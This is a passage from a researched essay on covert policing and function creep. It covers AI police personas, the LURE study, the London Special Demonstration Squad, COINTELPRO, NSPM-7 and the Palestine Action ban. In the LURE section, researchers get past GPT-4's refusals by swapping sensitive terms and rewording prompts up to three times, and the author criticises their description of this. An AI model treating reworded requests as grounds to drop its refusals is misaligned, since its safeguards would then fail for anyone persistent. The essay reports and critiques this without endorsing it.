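404 Media knew of no arrests as of summer 2024. Criminal Legal News reports that the sheriff had made none after six months and nearly half a million dollars, although his office was following a lead about arson. That sum is higher than the $360,000 in the contract, and may include other spending or be imprecise. Unless the fire was connected to trafficking, the arson lead, the only one the journal mentions, fell outside the purpose of the grant. Nobody would want the police to ignore it for that reason, but this is also how purposes widen without anyone deciding that they should, since a tool that has turned up evidence of arson is easy to describe as an arson tool in the next budget request.

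Other Arizona counties took less interest, or at least left fewer records. Yuma County decided not to renew its contract. In *Massive Blue (Cochise County Sheriff's Office)*, Koebler obtained 83 pages from a third county, some of them probably duplicates, which indicate contact with the company but don't prove a purchase. Yuma's decision is evidence against the idea that a force with such a tool will always find more uses for it. In the argument about falling costs, Volokh assumes that the first use was worth having.

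### Overwatch since 2025

Little more has become public. WBUR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026) announced an interview with Koebler about a company that offers AI personas to police departments across the country and whether the personas conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. In an October 2026 article for 404 Media about a police sting, Cole listed several cases in which investigators had used AI-generated pictures. She also mentioned Overwatch but attributed no arrests to it.

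Cole also wrote that police at the border use personas designed to monitor protesters and activists. She relies on documents from the 2025 investigation, which show that police paid for a product marketed partly for this purpose. It is not publicly known whether an Overwatch persona has ever talked to a real protester. Critics sometimes treat the presentation as proof that one has, but neither it nor the lack of transcripts settles the question.

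The lack of known arrests has several possible explanations. The software may not work very well, which would fit Yuma's decision. Trafficking investigations can also take years, so a product could be useful long before a case reached court. Or police may have made arrests and left the AI out of the paperwork. Criminal Legal News points to a Florida department that kept a cell-site simulator, a device that imitates a phone mast, out of its paperwork by treating it as a confidential informant.

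### Decoys with an officer behind them

The operations with proven results had narrower aims, and people did most of the talking. Sweetie, a virtual girl used in 2013, served only to identify would-be offenders, and the researchers who typed for her found hundreds. The comparison with Overwatch is a little unfair, because men contacted Sweetie, whereas a trafficker has no reason to write to a stranger. But it suggests that a decoy works best when approaching the decoy is itself the crime.

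Sweetie's automated successor kept to the same crime and still had to wait for users to approach it. Overwatch picks out possible suspects and then contacts them, which makes a mistake more serious. Someone wrongly identified by Sweetie's successor had at least started the conversation, while someone wrongly identified by Overwatch may only have posted an angry comment.

In 2026, American police have mostly used AI to create decoys' faces. In September, an FBI task force officer working with a police unit in Livonia, Michigan, opened an account on the dating app Taimi under the name "Caleb", with an AI-generated picture of a teenage boy and no stated age. A man messaged Caleb, and after they moved to WhatsApp he asked Caleb's age. The officer answered 15. Cole reports, citing the officer's affidavit, that the man said he was interested, exchanged explicit messages with Caleb for days and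 made plans to visit him.

Police used software far more to identify the man than to talk to him. The officer looked up his phone number in CLEAR, a commercial records database, and ran pictures of his face through Clearview AI, a face recognition service. On the day of the visit, police followed his car with Flock's number plate cameras and arrested him when he got out.

The officer could probably have let a chatbot write Caleb's side of the conversation, but there are good reasons not to. A defence lawyer can question the officer about every line, including why Caleb gave his age when he did. Entrapment would also be hard to claim, because the man wrote first, asked Caleb's age himself and carried on after hearing the answer. A prosecutor could show the same sequence from a chatbot's log, but nobody could question the chatbot about its aims.

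In the other cases Cole lists, investigators used the pictures for different purposes. In Connecticut, police arrested a 24-year-old man in August after he solicited an officer who used age-regression software to appear as a 14-year-old in videos. In a 2025 federal case, investigators used AI-generated images of children to catch a man who distributed abuse material, and he has since received a 12-year prison sentence. In 2024, New Mexico investigators set up a Snapchat account with AI-generated pictures of a child, and the state then sued the company, alleging that the app had recommended the account to dangerous users.

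New Mexico used the decoy for a new purpose, testing a company's product. It announced this in a public lawsuit that Snapchat could contest, so Koops would presumably not call it function creep. Anyone who thinks a technique should be limited to its original purpose has to explain what was wrong with New Mexico's use.

### The LURE experiment on Telegram

LURE, a system that Yao and colleagues described in a December 2025 study, reversed the roles in Caleb by having AI write the messages and humans check them. It shares its name with the Livonia police unit by coincidence. The study gives far more detail about its methods than anything on Overwatch does.

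To find sellers of paid video sex chats, the researchers had a language model suggest synonyms for their search terms. They collected the latest 1,000 messages and the pinned posts from each Telegram channel and asked the model whether the channel offered the service. Sometimes it refused to answer because of the sexual content. The researchers treated a refusal as a sign that the channel was worth checking and passed it to a human, so the model's refusals partly determined whom they looked at.

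LURE opened with a question about price that did not name any service. Once the seller replied, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, took over with instructions to play a casual, curious customer, keep its answers short and move towards a transaction. Text-recognition software read the text in any pictures, since sellers often put payment details in an image to get past keyword filters.

GPT-4 sometimes refused to play the customer too. The researchers therefore replaced sensitive terms in the prompts, so that "nude chat" became "chat", and if the model still refused, they reworded the instructions and tried again, up to three times. They describe this as overcoming false refusals while respecting the model's boundaries, which is too favorable a description of rewording requests the model had refused.

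The paper's counts are too inconsistent to support any exact figure. Its success rate of 56.6% is based on 30 of 53 sellers. Leaving out those who never replied raises the rate to 79%. In one passage, however, the team starts conversations with all 120 suspected sellers, which would lower it to 25%. The figure in the ethics section, just over 50 conversations, is probably right, but the price analysis uses 41 conversations when only 38 of the 53 sellers replied.

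It is even less certain whether the sellers took GPT-4 for a human. The researchers suspect that the eight who broke off had noticed the bot, but none of them said so, and they may instead have had a bad connection or lost interest. No conversation lasted more than about five rounds. Getting a price from a seller in that time is very different from keeping a protest group's trust for a year, and the experiment doesn't show whether software could do that. Newer models may also do better than GPT-4, which is several generations behind those now on sale.

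The results were decent as intelligence. The 30 sellers gave 62 payment details, about two-fifths of them inside images. More than nine-tenths of the details were for Alipay, WeChat Pay or USDT, a cryptocurrency that tracks the dollar, so a detective would know which companies to approach. One seller sent the chatbot to Mugua Video, an app that posed as a streaming service but offered adult shows and gambling, and rewarded users for recruiting others. The researchers then examined the app themselves.

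Another seller's account began with a labelled bot and then switched to replies that sounded human. The researchers could not tell whether a person or a second language model had taken over. Police chatbots will encounter more accounts like this as criminals automate their side of the conversation, and an admission typed by a chatbot proves little about the person who set it up.

A university review board approved the experiment, and a law professor advised the team throughout. The researchers bought nothing, kept no photos, ended a conversation if the seller seemed uncomfortable, and deleted the data afterwards. They said they collected no personally identifiable information, but this is hard to accept because they logged Telegram user IDs and asked people for payment accounts, and a detective could easily use either to identify someone.

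A more serious problem is that the researchers never saw a fraud. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that paid video sex is in a legal grey area in many countries, and because they stopped before paying, they could not distinguish a blackmailer from someone who would have provided the call as advertised. They nonetheless call the people they contacted cybercriminals. Some may have been sex workers, and others may have been working under duress. Police using the same method would have the same difficulty, with worse consequences for anyone they misidentified. The researchers protected these people mainly by deleting everything, which police could not do because they must keep the conversations as evidence, including for the defence.

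### What software does and what people still do

Between them, these systems automate every stage from finding a stranger to getting an answer, though no published case shows one system doing it all without human help. The table compares the three best-documented cases. The Overwatch column describes the product as sold.

| Step | Overwatch | LURE study | Michigan sting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding people | Software scans social media | Software searches Telegram, and humans settle doubtful cases | The suspect writes to the decoy |
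| Creating the persona | Massive Blue supplies it | Researchers write the instructions | An officer, with an AI-generated picture |
| Writing messages | Software | GPT-4, after a standard opening | The officer |
| Checking messages before sending | Not publicly known | Researchers read every one | The officer writes them |
| Identifying the person | Not publicly known | Nobody, and the team anonymised its data | The officer, with face recognition and databases |
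| Deciding on an arrest | Police | Does not arise | Police |

Research on related tasks is similarly uneven. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies, most of them on using AI to gather and analyse publicly available information. It found many studies of collection and analysis but few of verification, reporting or decision support. More than twenty of the studies raise concerns about hallucination, the tendency of language models to invent things. Only one measured the hallucination rate of a complete system built for this work. The rate was 4%, under favourable conditions that others cannot reproduce.

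Even that rate would matter for covert AI. If software summarised 300 conversations for a busy detective and 4% of the summaries contained invented details, twelve people would have false information in their police files. Newer models probably invent less, but how much less has to be measured. Palmieri and colleagues also found that researchers had tested AI agents only under benign conditions. Suspects, however, lie, and some will feed a persona false information about a rival once they guess what it is.

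They conclude that software should help collect and sort material while human analysts verify it, write the reports and support the decisions. This suits covert AI fairly well, but it doesn't cover the conversation itself, where a message can do harm before an analyst sees it. LURE's researchers checked its messages as an ethical precaution, but they could have stopped at any time. Pinal County has not said whether anyone checked its personas' messages.

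## How did undercover policing spread to political groups?

Human officers have spied on protesters for decades. The best-documented case is the Special Demonstration Squad (SDS), a secret unit of London's Metropolitan Police that infiltrated political groups from 1968 to 2008. Police set it up to prepare for a single march, and a public inquiry has since published enough documents to show how it became permanent.

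### A squad for one march

On 17 March 1968, a demonstration against the Vietnam War ended in a fight with police near the US embassy in Grosvenor Square. The Home Secretary told parliament that 117 police officers were injured and 45 demonstrators needed treatment. The Vietnam Solidarity Campaign then planned a larger march for October. By the end of July, Conrad Dixon, a detective chief inspector in Special Branch, the part of the force that gathered political intelligence, had formed a squad to find out what the marchers intended. This account comes from the Undercover Policing Inquiry's *tranche 1 interim report* (2023), in which the inquiry's chair, Sir John Mitting, covers the squad's first 14 years.

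Dixon had at most 16 officers in the field. They gave false names if they had to, dressed more scruffily than usual and went to branch meetings, where hardly anyone worried about security. In Notting Hill, they heard speakers suggest using penknives on police horses and setting fire to vehicles. An activist handed one officer a leaflet with instructions for making grenades, and she later gave evidence at the trial that sent him to prison for two years. Two other officers joined a branch in Havering that wanted only a peaceful march, and they took part in it.

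The operation makes a good case for undercover work. The Home Secretary was under pressure to ban the march, and he could refuse partly because he knew from Dixon's weekly reports what to expect. Dixon also played down press stories about large stocks of petrol bombs. On 27 October the main procession kept to its agreed route without a single arrest, while police held back a breakaway crowd that tried to reach the embassy. Mitting judged the deployment proportionate and lawful, with the possible exception that officers may have lied about who they were to get into a few private homes.

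### How the squad became permanent

Some of the officers expected the squad to close after the march, but Dixon wanted it to continue. On 8 November he wrote to his superior that the past three months had shown what long-term infiltration of extreme left-wing groups would require, starting with money for a headquarters flat. His commander supported him because activists were planning another large demonstration for the spring, and noted that the Security Service (MI5) welcomed the plan. James Waddell, the senior official for policing at the Home Office, did not think the squad should become permanent, but in December he approved funding until midsummer 1969.

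Dixon also proposed some sensible limits. Officers would normally serve for one year. They would not hold office in a group, chair meetings, draft leaflets, speak in public or initiate activity. One officer would stay outside the groups so that she could gather and give evidence of serious crime. But none of the surviving officers from that period had known of these proposals, and Dixon left the squad in May 1969.

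That month his superior, Chief Superintendent Arthur Cunningham, wrote that it was now possible to look at "the larger canvas of the political scene" and decide on new aims. He listed four, which were to report what militants intended to do at demonstrations, identify the people who planned or attended them, collect evidence of offences, and record information for long-term intelligence. Cunningham thought the last three alone would amply justify the squad, although Dixon had created it for the first. The inquiry found no evidence that the Home Office received this memorandum. The Home Office's file on the squad is missing, but Mitting finds it inconceivable that Waddell did not know in general terms what the officers were doing.

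A week later, an assistant commissioner asked Waddell to fund the squad until the end of the year. He acknowledged that political demonstrations had become less violent, but did not feel that "we are out of the wood yet". He added that the groups were becoming more careful about security, so the squad would be hard to recreate if police needed it again. Volokh's argument about falling costs applies here too, since keeping a squad costs less than building a new one. The assistant commissioner's reasoning could also justify the squad in any year, because police could cite either current violence or the risk that it would return.

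By the end of 1969 only seven officers remained in the field, but they were gathering information on 19 groups, up from eight in May. The squad's new head admitted that the groups he was watching for trouble had won little support for their causes. He then argued that Northern Ireland was likely to attract extremists on the mainland, and the assistant commissioner gave the same reason in his next request for funding.

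The Home Office renewed the squad every year. In letters between 1969 and 1971, officials recognised that the unit could become an embarrassment. The renewals seem to have depended on whether the squad was still useful, and a working squad can nearly always point to something useful it has done. Nothing in the inquiry's account suggests that anyone had decided in advance what would justify closing it.

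The police came closest to asking that question in early 1976, when a commander suggested a review. Four of the five officers who carried it out had served in the squad or managed it, judging by the inquiry's list of witnesses. They found that violence at demonstrations had declined, and concluded that keeping 12 officers undercover was fully justified. The review is a fairly clear example of Volokh's point about backers who judge their own policy. Its terms of reference also left out the effect on the people under surveillance.

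Dixon's limits had meanwhile disappeared. Officers stayed for years and, with their managers' encouragement, became branch treasurers and membership secretaries because these posts gave them better information. One officer moved on his own initiative into the Troops Out Movement, which wanted British soldiers to leave Northern Ireland, and became its membership and affiliation secretary.

### Who wanted the reports

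Public order remained the squad's stated purpose, and its reports did help. In August 1981, an officer's information about plans for a demonstration let senior police avoid sending large numbers of officers to what turned out to be a non-event. But when the far-right National Front marched through Lewisham in 1977, the squad mostly confirmed what was already obvious, that left-wing groups would try to stop the march. It gave no warning of the 1981 Brixton riots because the groups it had joined did not start them. The Undercover Policing Inquiry identified 13 incidents between 1975 and 1980 that police handled successfully thanks to advance intelligence. It could link only six of them to the squad, though other reports may have been lost.

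The inquiry recovered roughly 2,600 of the squad's reports from April 1975 to May 1978. About 1,400 dealt with the identity and lives of individuals, and 1,200 with the meetings and activities of groups. Only 200 of the 2,600, or one in thirteen, covered plans for events that might have affected public order. The true share of such reports was probably a little higher, because the Security Service kept more of its copies than the police did and was less interested in marches. One officer, Richard Clark, produced 115 surviving reports in under two years, and two of them concerned an event that could have required a significant police presence.

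The reports on individuals covered political views, work, personality, relationships and family life. Special Branch opened a file on nearly anyone whose name came up more than a few times, and it seems to have kept some of these files to the present day. Former managers told the inquiry that it was up to the "customers" to decide what was useful.

The main user of this material was the Security Service, which monitored subversion. Official guidance in 1970 defined as subversive any organisation or individual whose purpose was to undermine or overthrow the established democratic order, a definition that did not require a crime. Barry Moss, a former manager of the squad, said that if the Security Service called something subversive, you took its word for it. The Home Office paid for the squad, the police ran it and the Security Service decided much of its purpose, so none of them had much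 reason to ask whether the arrangement was worthwhile.

Some officials had doubts. In 1972 the Cabinet Secretary, Sir Burke Trend, summarised the long-standing view that these groups were troublesome but did not amount to an organised conspiracy against the state. In 1980 David Heaton, who signed the Home Office's renewals from 1979 to 1981, asked how police could justify investigating subversion when the definition covered lawful activities. The Home Office did not answer until December 1984, when it told chief constables in a confidential letter that the term included organisations operating within the law. Mitting calls this answer "questionable".

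The SDS expanded in all four directions. It took on new targets after the Vietnam campaign and a new purpose, gathering long-term intelligence. It lowered its threshold for infiltration, so officers joined groups that posed no immediate threat but might one day. The Security Service began using its reports, and from about 1999 a second police unit, the National Public Order Intelligence Unit, also infiltrated political groups. The squad's aims do not appear to have included changing activists' opinions, unlike those of COINTELPRO, the FBI programme that set out to disrupt American political groups.

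### The findings of 2023

Mitting accepted two grounds on which a police force could have justified infiltrating a political group for years. One was preventing or investigating serious crime, including terrorism, and the other was a real threat to the safety or well-being of the state. He applied the standards of the time, when the Cold War and the conflict in Northern Ireland were under way. Only three of the groups that the squad penetrated between 1968 and 1982 met either test. They were Provisional Sinn Féin (the political wing of the IRA) and two groups that he identified only in a closed report.

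The remaining justification was public order, which Mitting accepted as a genuine purpose. But the squad's methods required officers to befriend people, enter their private lives, get into their homes by deception, and take posts in which they handled confidential information such as bank details. Officers had also adopted the identities of dead children. Senior police and the Home Office never addressed any of this. Mitting concluded that the end did not justify the means, and that if the authorities had faced these issues, they could hardly have avoided closing the squad. He also thought the squad would have ended quickly if the public had known of its methods.

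The finding that three groups were legitimate targets covers only the years up to 1982. The press figure of more than 1,000 groups spied on covers both the Special Demonstration Squad (SDS) and the National Public Order Intelligence Unit until about 2010, and the inquiry has not yet reported on most of those deployments. Reports put the total number of undercover officers in the two units over the whole period at either 139 or 144, probably because the role or status of a few officers is uncertain.

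Some of Mitting's findings favour the police. He found that the great majority of officers and their managers did their work conscientiously and believed that it was lawful and in the public interest. A few did dangerous work that took great courage. He also rejected the idea that political bias explained why the squad did not infiltrate the far right in these years. Special Branch already had excellent sources there, and an officer might have had to take part in violence to prove himself.

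Police could also argue that nobody knows in advance which group will turn violent, and that waiting for a second Grosvenor Square would have been irresponsible. That is a good reason to look into a group, but a poor one for staying years after finding that its members mostly hold badly attended meetings, as one officer did in a series of small Trotskyist parties.

### The inquiry in late 2026

Theresa May, then Home Secretary, announced the inquiry in 2015, after journalists, activists and women whom officers had deceived into sexual relationships exposed the squad. She expected it to take about three years. It heard its last open evidence on the SDS in September 2026, according to The Justice Gap's *The uncertain future of the Spycops inquiry*. The same article describes an internal report from about 2014 or 2015 in which the Metropolitan Police listed 24 allegations of sexual relationships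 against 19 undercover officers and accepted that there had been an overall corporate failing. Prosecutors were reviewing evidence against former officers in August 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Spies Who Infiltrated Activist Groups Could Face Charges* (2026).

Mitting will retire in 2027, when his report on the rest of the squad's history is due. On 16 July 2026 the Home Secretary opened a consultation on what should happen after that. In Hansard's *Written Statements* (2026), ministers said they were concerned about the inquiry's length, its cost of £137 million by the end of March, and the delay for the people affected. The alternatives to a full inquiry were a narrower one, a review without statutory powers, or voluntary disclosure by the police to victims. Ministers promised a decision in the autumn.

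By 9 November the campaigners were still waiting for the Home Office's report on the consultation, according to Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *Spycops Survivors' Damning Report on State's Bid to Stop Inquiry* (2026). They had analysed 2,690 letters to the Home Office and found that all of them opposed cutting the inquiry short, but this proves little because they had urged their allies to write. Their complaint about a conflict of interest is stronger, because Lord Hanson, the minister overseeing the consultation, was the policing minister in 2009, when a unit that the inquiry has yet to examine was still at work.

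The unfinished part of the inquiry matters most for anyone writing rules today. Kellys Solicitors (2026), a firm acting for people whom the police spied on, objected that the inquiry had yet to examine the national unit, undercover policing outside the two units, and current practice. The squad operated for eight years after the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, under which British police still authorise undercover officers. PILC's *the sds was not a rogue unit*, by campaigning lawyers, cites a Special Branch strategy for 2005–06 that named the Stop the War Coalition among its targets. If that is right, the modern law did not by itself return undercover policing to fighting crime. The inquiry could establish why, but it needs a chair to do so.

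### Minneapolis: false accounts and no crime

An SDS officer had to spend years undercover to infiltrate a group, but a false social media account takes minutes to set up. Minneapolis police used such accounts much as the SDS used its officers, without needing a special squad.

After a Minneapolis officer murdered George Floyd in 2020, the Minnesota Department of Human Rights, which enforces the state's civil rights law, investigated the city's police for almost two years. In April 2022 it concluded that officers had used covert accounts to watch and contact Black people, Black organisations and elected officials for reasons unrelated to criminal activity. Officers sent friend requests and private messages and joined discussions while posing as like-minded people. Some told the people they contacted that they had met at a demonstration. One officer posed as a Black resident and sent the local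 branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, a message criticising it. The department found no comparable use of covert accounts against white supremacist groups.

These findings come from an enforcement agency, not a court, but the city later signed a court-enforceable agreement with the department to reform its police. They show that undercover policing spread to new targets and that officers needed no suspicion of a crime to use it. The message to the NAACP also had a new purpose. Criticising an organisation is a poor way to get information from it, so the officer was probably using persuasion rather than elicitation, to influence the branch or discourage its members.

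No document seems to have extended the use of the accounts from crime to politics, as Cunningham's memorandum did for the SDS. Police had the accounts for legitimate investigations, and some officers used them for other purposes. Memphis police used a false account in a similar way, even though a court order forbade them to gather political intelligence. Without a squad, there was also no annual renewal at which an official could have questioned the practice, however unlikely that was.

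### Redefining crime: NSPM-7

Police in London and Minneapolis went beyond the prevention of crime. A government can produce a similar result by treating more political activity as crime or terrorism, even if its police stay within the rules. A law that permits covert conversational AI "to prevent criminal offences" would then apply to more people without any change to its wording.

President Trump moved in this direction on 25 September 2025, when he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), on domestic terrorism and organised political violence. He cited the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk two weeks earlier, the attempts on his own life, the killing of a health insurance executive and attacks on immigration officers. He argued that these were part of organised campaigns and that investigators had to break up the networks behind them before more people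 died. A government that ignored a run of political killings would be failing at its job, and preventing violence is a normal aim of policing.

The problem is that NSPM-7 describes the people to look for by opinions that Americans may lawfully hold. It lists anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism and anti-Christianity among the common threads of the violence, along with extremism on migration, race and gender. It also calls for the Attorney General to prioritize politically motivated acts ranging from threats of violence to trespass and civil disorder. Trespass is already an offence, but many peaceful sit-ins involve it, and few people would have called it terrorism.

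Trump's memorandum, NSPM-7, changed where investigators look, though it could not create a new crime. Federal law defines domestic terrorism but has no general offence of that name, and no statute lets a president ban a domestic group as the British government can. The memorandum assigns the work to the Joint Terrorism Task Forces, in which the FBI works with local police, and in December 2025 the Attorney General told the FBI to compile a list of groups that may be involved in domestic terrorism. If a task force officer had wanted to put a persona into an anti-capitalist reading group before the memorandum, he would have had to explain why the group was relevant to terrorism. Now he can cite a presidential document that treats the group's opinions as a warning sign.

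NSPM-7 therefore widens the range of targets and lowers the threshold for investigating them. The FBI's guidelines still forbid it to investigate people solely for what they lawfully say, so an officer would need another reason, but that reason is easier to find when minor offences such as trespass count towards it. The memorandum does not mention covert AI, and there is no public evidence that a task force has used a persona because of it.

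### Redefining crime: the ban on Palestine Action

Britain went further, because a minister there can ban a group. Palestine Action campaigned against arms companies that it linked to Israel, often by breaking in and damaging equipment. *UK ban on Palestine Action is challenged at top court* (Tobin, 2026) reported that most of the incidents before the ban targeted defence firms, and that they culminated in a break-in that damaged two planes at the Royal Air Force base at Brize Norton. The government banned the group as a terrorist organisation in July 2025. MPs approved the ban by 385 votes to 26, in a single vote that also covered two violent far-right organisations.

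The ban on Palestine Action required no new definition of terrorism because the Terrorism Act 2000 already covered serious damage to property that is meant to influence a government and advance a political cause. Ministers argued that the group's attacks met this definition, and that people could still campaign for the Palestinians by other means. At the Supreme Court, the government's lawyer said the group was not a "non-violent protest group", according to Al-Monitor's *UK government defends Palestine Action ban in Supreme Court* (2026).

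Three High Court judges ruled against the ban on Palestine Action in February 2026. On 15 June, five Court of Appeal judges reversed that decision and held that the interference with free expression was "justified and proportionate", according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Palestine Action proscription is lawful, Court of Appeal rules* (2026). The group's co-founder, Huda Ammori, took the case to the Supreme Court, where she argued that only 1% of the group's activities could be defined as terrorist. The court reserved its judgment on 5 November, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026).

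Burglary and criminal damage were offences before the ban on Palestine Action, so police could already send undercover officers after the people who broke into factories. The ban made it an offence to belong to the group or invite support for it, punishable by up to 14 years in prison, and a lesser offence to display something that suggests support. Police then made mass arrests at several protests. More than 700 cases were due to go ahead after the Court of Appeal's ruling, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Over 700 cases against Palestine Action supporters set to go ahead* (2026).

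This changes what a persona could do. Before July 2025, an officer needed a reason to think that the group's admirers were planning or hiding a crime before talking to them. Now some admirers may commit an offence by what they write in the chat. A persona called Maya could therefore work almost as well as Sweetie did just by asking people what they thought of Palestine Action. A supporter who tried to win her over might say enough to be prosecuted, although a court would have to decide whether the law covers encouragement directed at a chatbot. No public evidence suggests that British police have tried this.

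The ban both adds new targets and lowers the threshold, since holding up a sign is much less serious than breaking into an air base. It is less clear whether this is function creep. Koops objected to changes in kind that happen without the discussion they deserve, and this ban has had a parliamentary vote, large protests and hearings in three courts. But nearly all of that discussion was about the ban itself. Its effect on undercover policing followed automatically, and MPs did not vote on it separately.

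Ammori also argued that the ban undermined counter-terrorism law. Green similarly argues, in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law*, that the Court of Appeal's ruling combines an already broad law with broad powers for ministers. If the Supreme Court agrees with the Court of Appeal, a future Home Secretary will find it easier to ban another group that damages property for a political cause. If it sides with Ammori, police will lose this reason for talking to the group's supporters under a false identity, even though the law on undercover work will not have changed.

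## How did crime prevention turn into covert persuasion?

The officers of the Special Demonstration Squad mostly watched and reported. In the United States, FBI agents also tried to change what members of political groups believed and did, under a set of programmes known as COINTELPRO that ran from 1956 to 1971. They said they were doing it to prevent violence.

Crime prevention leads to persuasion more readily than detection does, because it succeeds only if somebody acts differently from how they otherwise would have. A detective who wants to know who burned down an office needs information, and once she has it, the arsonist's opinions don't matter to her. Eliciting information can still be enough to prevent a crime when someone has a plan, because police who learn the date of an arson attack can be waiting at the site. But if police only suspect that certain opinions may one day lead to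 a plan, there is no plan to discover, so they can either wait or try to change the opinions.

### How the FBI reasoned

The FBI ran five COINTELPROs, short for "counterintelligence programs", against the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan and similar "white hate" groups, Black nationalists, and the New Left, a loose term for the student and anti-war movements. The fullest account is the Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), a staff report for the Senate committee that investigated American intelligence agencies. The staff studied more than 20,000 pages of FBI documents and took testimony from many of the agents, so much of the evidence is in the FBI's own words.

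The FBI's witnesses traced the first programme to Supreme Court rulings that had made it very difficult to prosecute Communists. Later programmes began similarly, when the public wanted the FBI to deal with a threat that ordinary law enforcement seemed unable to handle. The FBI therefore used covert action as a substitute for prosecution, mainly where it had no case to bring.

Every FBI witness said that the purpose of his programme was to deter violence. The agents meant keeping groups small, not stopping particular attacks. They reasoned that a smaller group would commit less violence, so the FBI should discourage even non-violent people from joining. The committee accepted that preventing violence was a proper aim. But this reasoning applies to any group that might turn violent, and no group can prove that it never will. Martin Luther King preached non-violence, and the FBI targeted him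 partly because he might abandon it. It also listed his organisation, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, among the Black nationalist "hate-type" groups. George Moore, who headed the section responsible, knew of no violent tendencies in the organisation and said that his section had "inherited" it as a target.

The targets became more varied with nearly every new programme. The FBI conceded that the Socialist Workers Party had never engaged in organised violence. In the letter that started the programme against it, the FBI complained that the party openly ran candidates for public office and supported causes such as Castro's Cuba and racial integration in the South.

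The programme against the Klan is the best argument for the FBI's methods. Agents targeted almost only the 17 Klan organisations and nine other groups on the original list, some of whose members used violence, and they used the most harmful techniques comparatively little. Moore called it one of the most effective programmes he had seen the Bureau handle. The head of the COINTELPRO unit thought the FBI might eventually have succeeded without covert action, but perhaps not as well or as quickly. The FBI's good informants inside the Klan seem to have kept the targeting precise, which suggests that covert disruption is easier to confine when police already know who the violent people are, though police are then also better placed to arrest them.

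### Who approved the operations

The FBI controlled COINTELPRO tightly. Field offices sent proposals to headquarters, where a supervisor made a recommendation. The decision then went to an assistant director or someone more senior, often the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover. Headquarters approved 2,370 of the 3,247 proposed actions, or 73%. Officials looked harder at operations that were likely to hurt someone. The supervisor of the New Left programme testified that before recommending an anonymous letter to someone's spouse, he would want to know what the FBI would gain if the couple separated, and whether it was "worth it".

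This process had many of the features people now ask for in an authorisation. For each operation, a senior official considered a named target and method, weighed the harm against the benefit, and recorded the decision. But these officials shared the aims of the agents who proposed the operations, and they counted damage to a political group as a benefit. Inspectors who visited field offices checked that the offices were taking part energetically. The head of the inspectors testified that his job was to ask whether the programme was effective, not whether it was proper.

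The definition of COINTELPRO was vague enough that some actions escaped the process. Many of its techniques, such as contacting a target's employer, were also ordinary investigative methods, and the FBI filed some of its operations against King as investigation. Outside the FBI, several attorneys general and presidential advisers received letters that referred, usually indirectly, to the programmes against the Communists and the Klan. The committee found no record that any of these officials asked for more information.

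### What the operations did

The FBI justified COINTELPRO by the need to prevent violence, but in Chicago it used the programme to try to provoke violence against the Black Panthers, a militant Black organisation and one of the programme's main targets. It wrote anonymously to the leader of the Blackstone Rangers, a street gang, that the Panthers were said to have ordered his killing. Agents described shooting as "second nature" to the gang, and one result they hoped for was "reprisals" against the Panthers' leaders.

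Field offices reported that other actions had led to at least four assaults. In San Diego, agents sent a critical article from the Panthers' newspaper to the leader of a rival organisation called US, and noted that he might retaliate. They later reported that members of US had assaulted someone selling the newspaper, which the office counted as a success.

The FBI used a physically gentler method against a woman who was an officer of ACTION, a biracial civil rights group, and helped run her city's branch of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, an anti-war organisation. Informants reported that her husband had been asking suspicious questions about her and the Black men in ACTION, but they did not know whether she had been unfaithful. The FBI sent him an anonymous letter meant to confirm his suspicions, hoping that both organisations would lose her. Four months later the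 field office reported that the couple had separated after a series of arguments. It believed that the letter had contributed strongly, though it was probably not the only cause. Because the husband was already suspicious, nobody can say how much difference the letter made.

Other operations had no connection with violence. Agents mailed 50 copies of an article headed "Rabbi in Vietnam Says Withdrawal Not the Answer" to members of an anti-war committee and to professors, to convince them that American foreign policy was correct. The professors belonged to no other organisation that the FBI considered subversive. The Senate committee thought such mailings violated nobody's civil rights but doubted that the FBI should be in "the anonymous propaganda business". The mailings show most clearly how far the FBI had moved from crime prevention, because it was by then arguing for a government policy.

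The FBI also used personas. Agents invented "Lester Johnson" and, under his name, wrote letters to a militant anti-communist group, telephoned it, offered it money and suggested what it should do next. Its members, who evidently took Johnson for a sympathiser, distributed leaflets against a lawyer running for a judgeship and disrupted a dinner at which an alleged Communist was due to speak. The agents used Johnson to get people to act, and they had to write every letter and make every call themselves.

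Headquarters told field offices to claim credit whenever they were unsure whether an action had caused a result, and successful agents often received a commendation or a bonus. Even so, agents reported results for only 527 actions, or 22% of those that headquarters approved. Some effects no doubt went unnoticed, but many of the mailings probably achieved nothing. The reported successes include broken friendships, lost jobs and fights.

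FBI officials defended the programmes by saying that lives were at stake. Moore pointed out that people had thrown bombs and killed police officers in those years, and that nobody could count the lives saved when someone left a group in time. Clarence Kelley, who became director after the programmes had ended, said that doing less would have been an abdication of responsibility, though he admitted that there had been some substantial abuses. Moore was right that the lives saved could not be counted, but this also meant that no result could have shown him that the programme was failing. The FBI could take credit for any fall in violence and treat any rise as a reason for more prevention.

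The FBI ended the programmes in April 1971, after burglars exposed them, and the Justice Department issued guidelines for the Bureau's domestic investigations in 1976.

### Britain's undisclosed messages

Modern governments have used much milder methods for a similar purpose. The British Home Office set up its Research, Information and Communications Unit (RICU) in 2007. Since 2011 the unit has been responsible for spreading counter-extremism messages under Prevent, the government's strategy for stopping people from becoming terrorists. In May 2016 The Guardian revealed that RICU was running covert campaigns to bring about "attitudinal and behavioural change" among young British Muslims. According to the story, which the Middle East Forum's *Revealed* reproduces, officials were worried about how persuasive Islamic State's online propaganda had become.

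The unit outsourced much of the work to a London media company, which made websites, leaflets, videos and radio content. Community organisations then presented the campaigns as their own. Statewatch's *UK government 'running covert counter-extremism propaganda campaign'* identifies the company as Breakthrough Media and reports that some of the charities fronting its campaigns were not fully informed either. IBTimes UK reported that one campaign, Help for Syria, delivered leaflets to 760,000 homes. A Home Office catalogue from March 2015 listed another, #MakingAStand, as a "RICU Product". The catalogue was marked "Not for public discourse", according to Statewatch's *UK 'grassroots' anti-extremism campaign produced by Home Office*.

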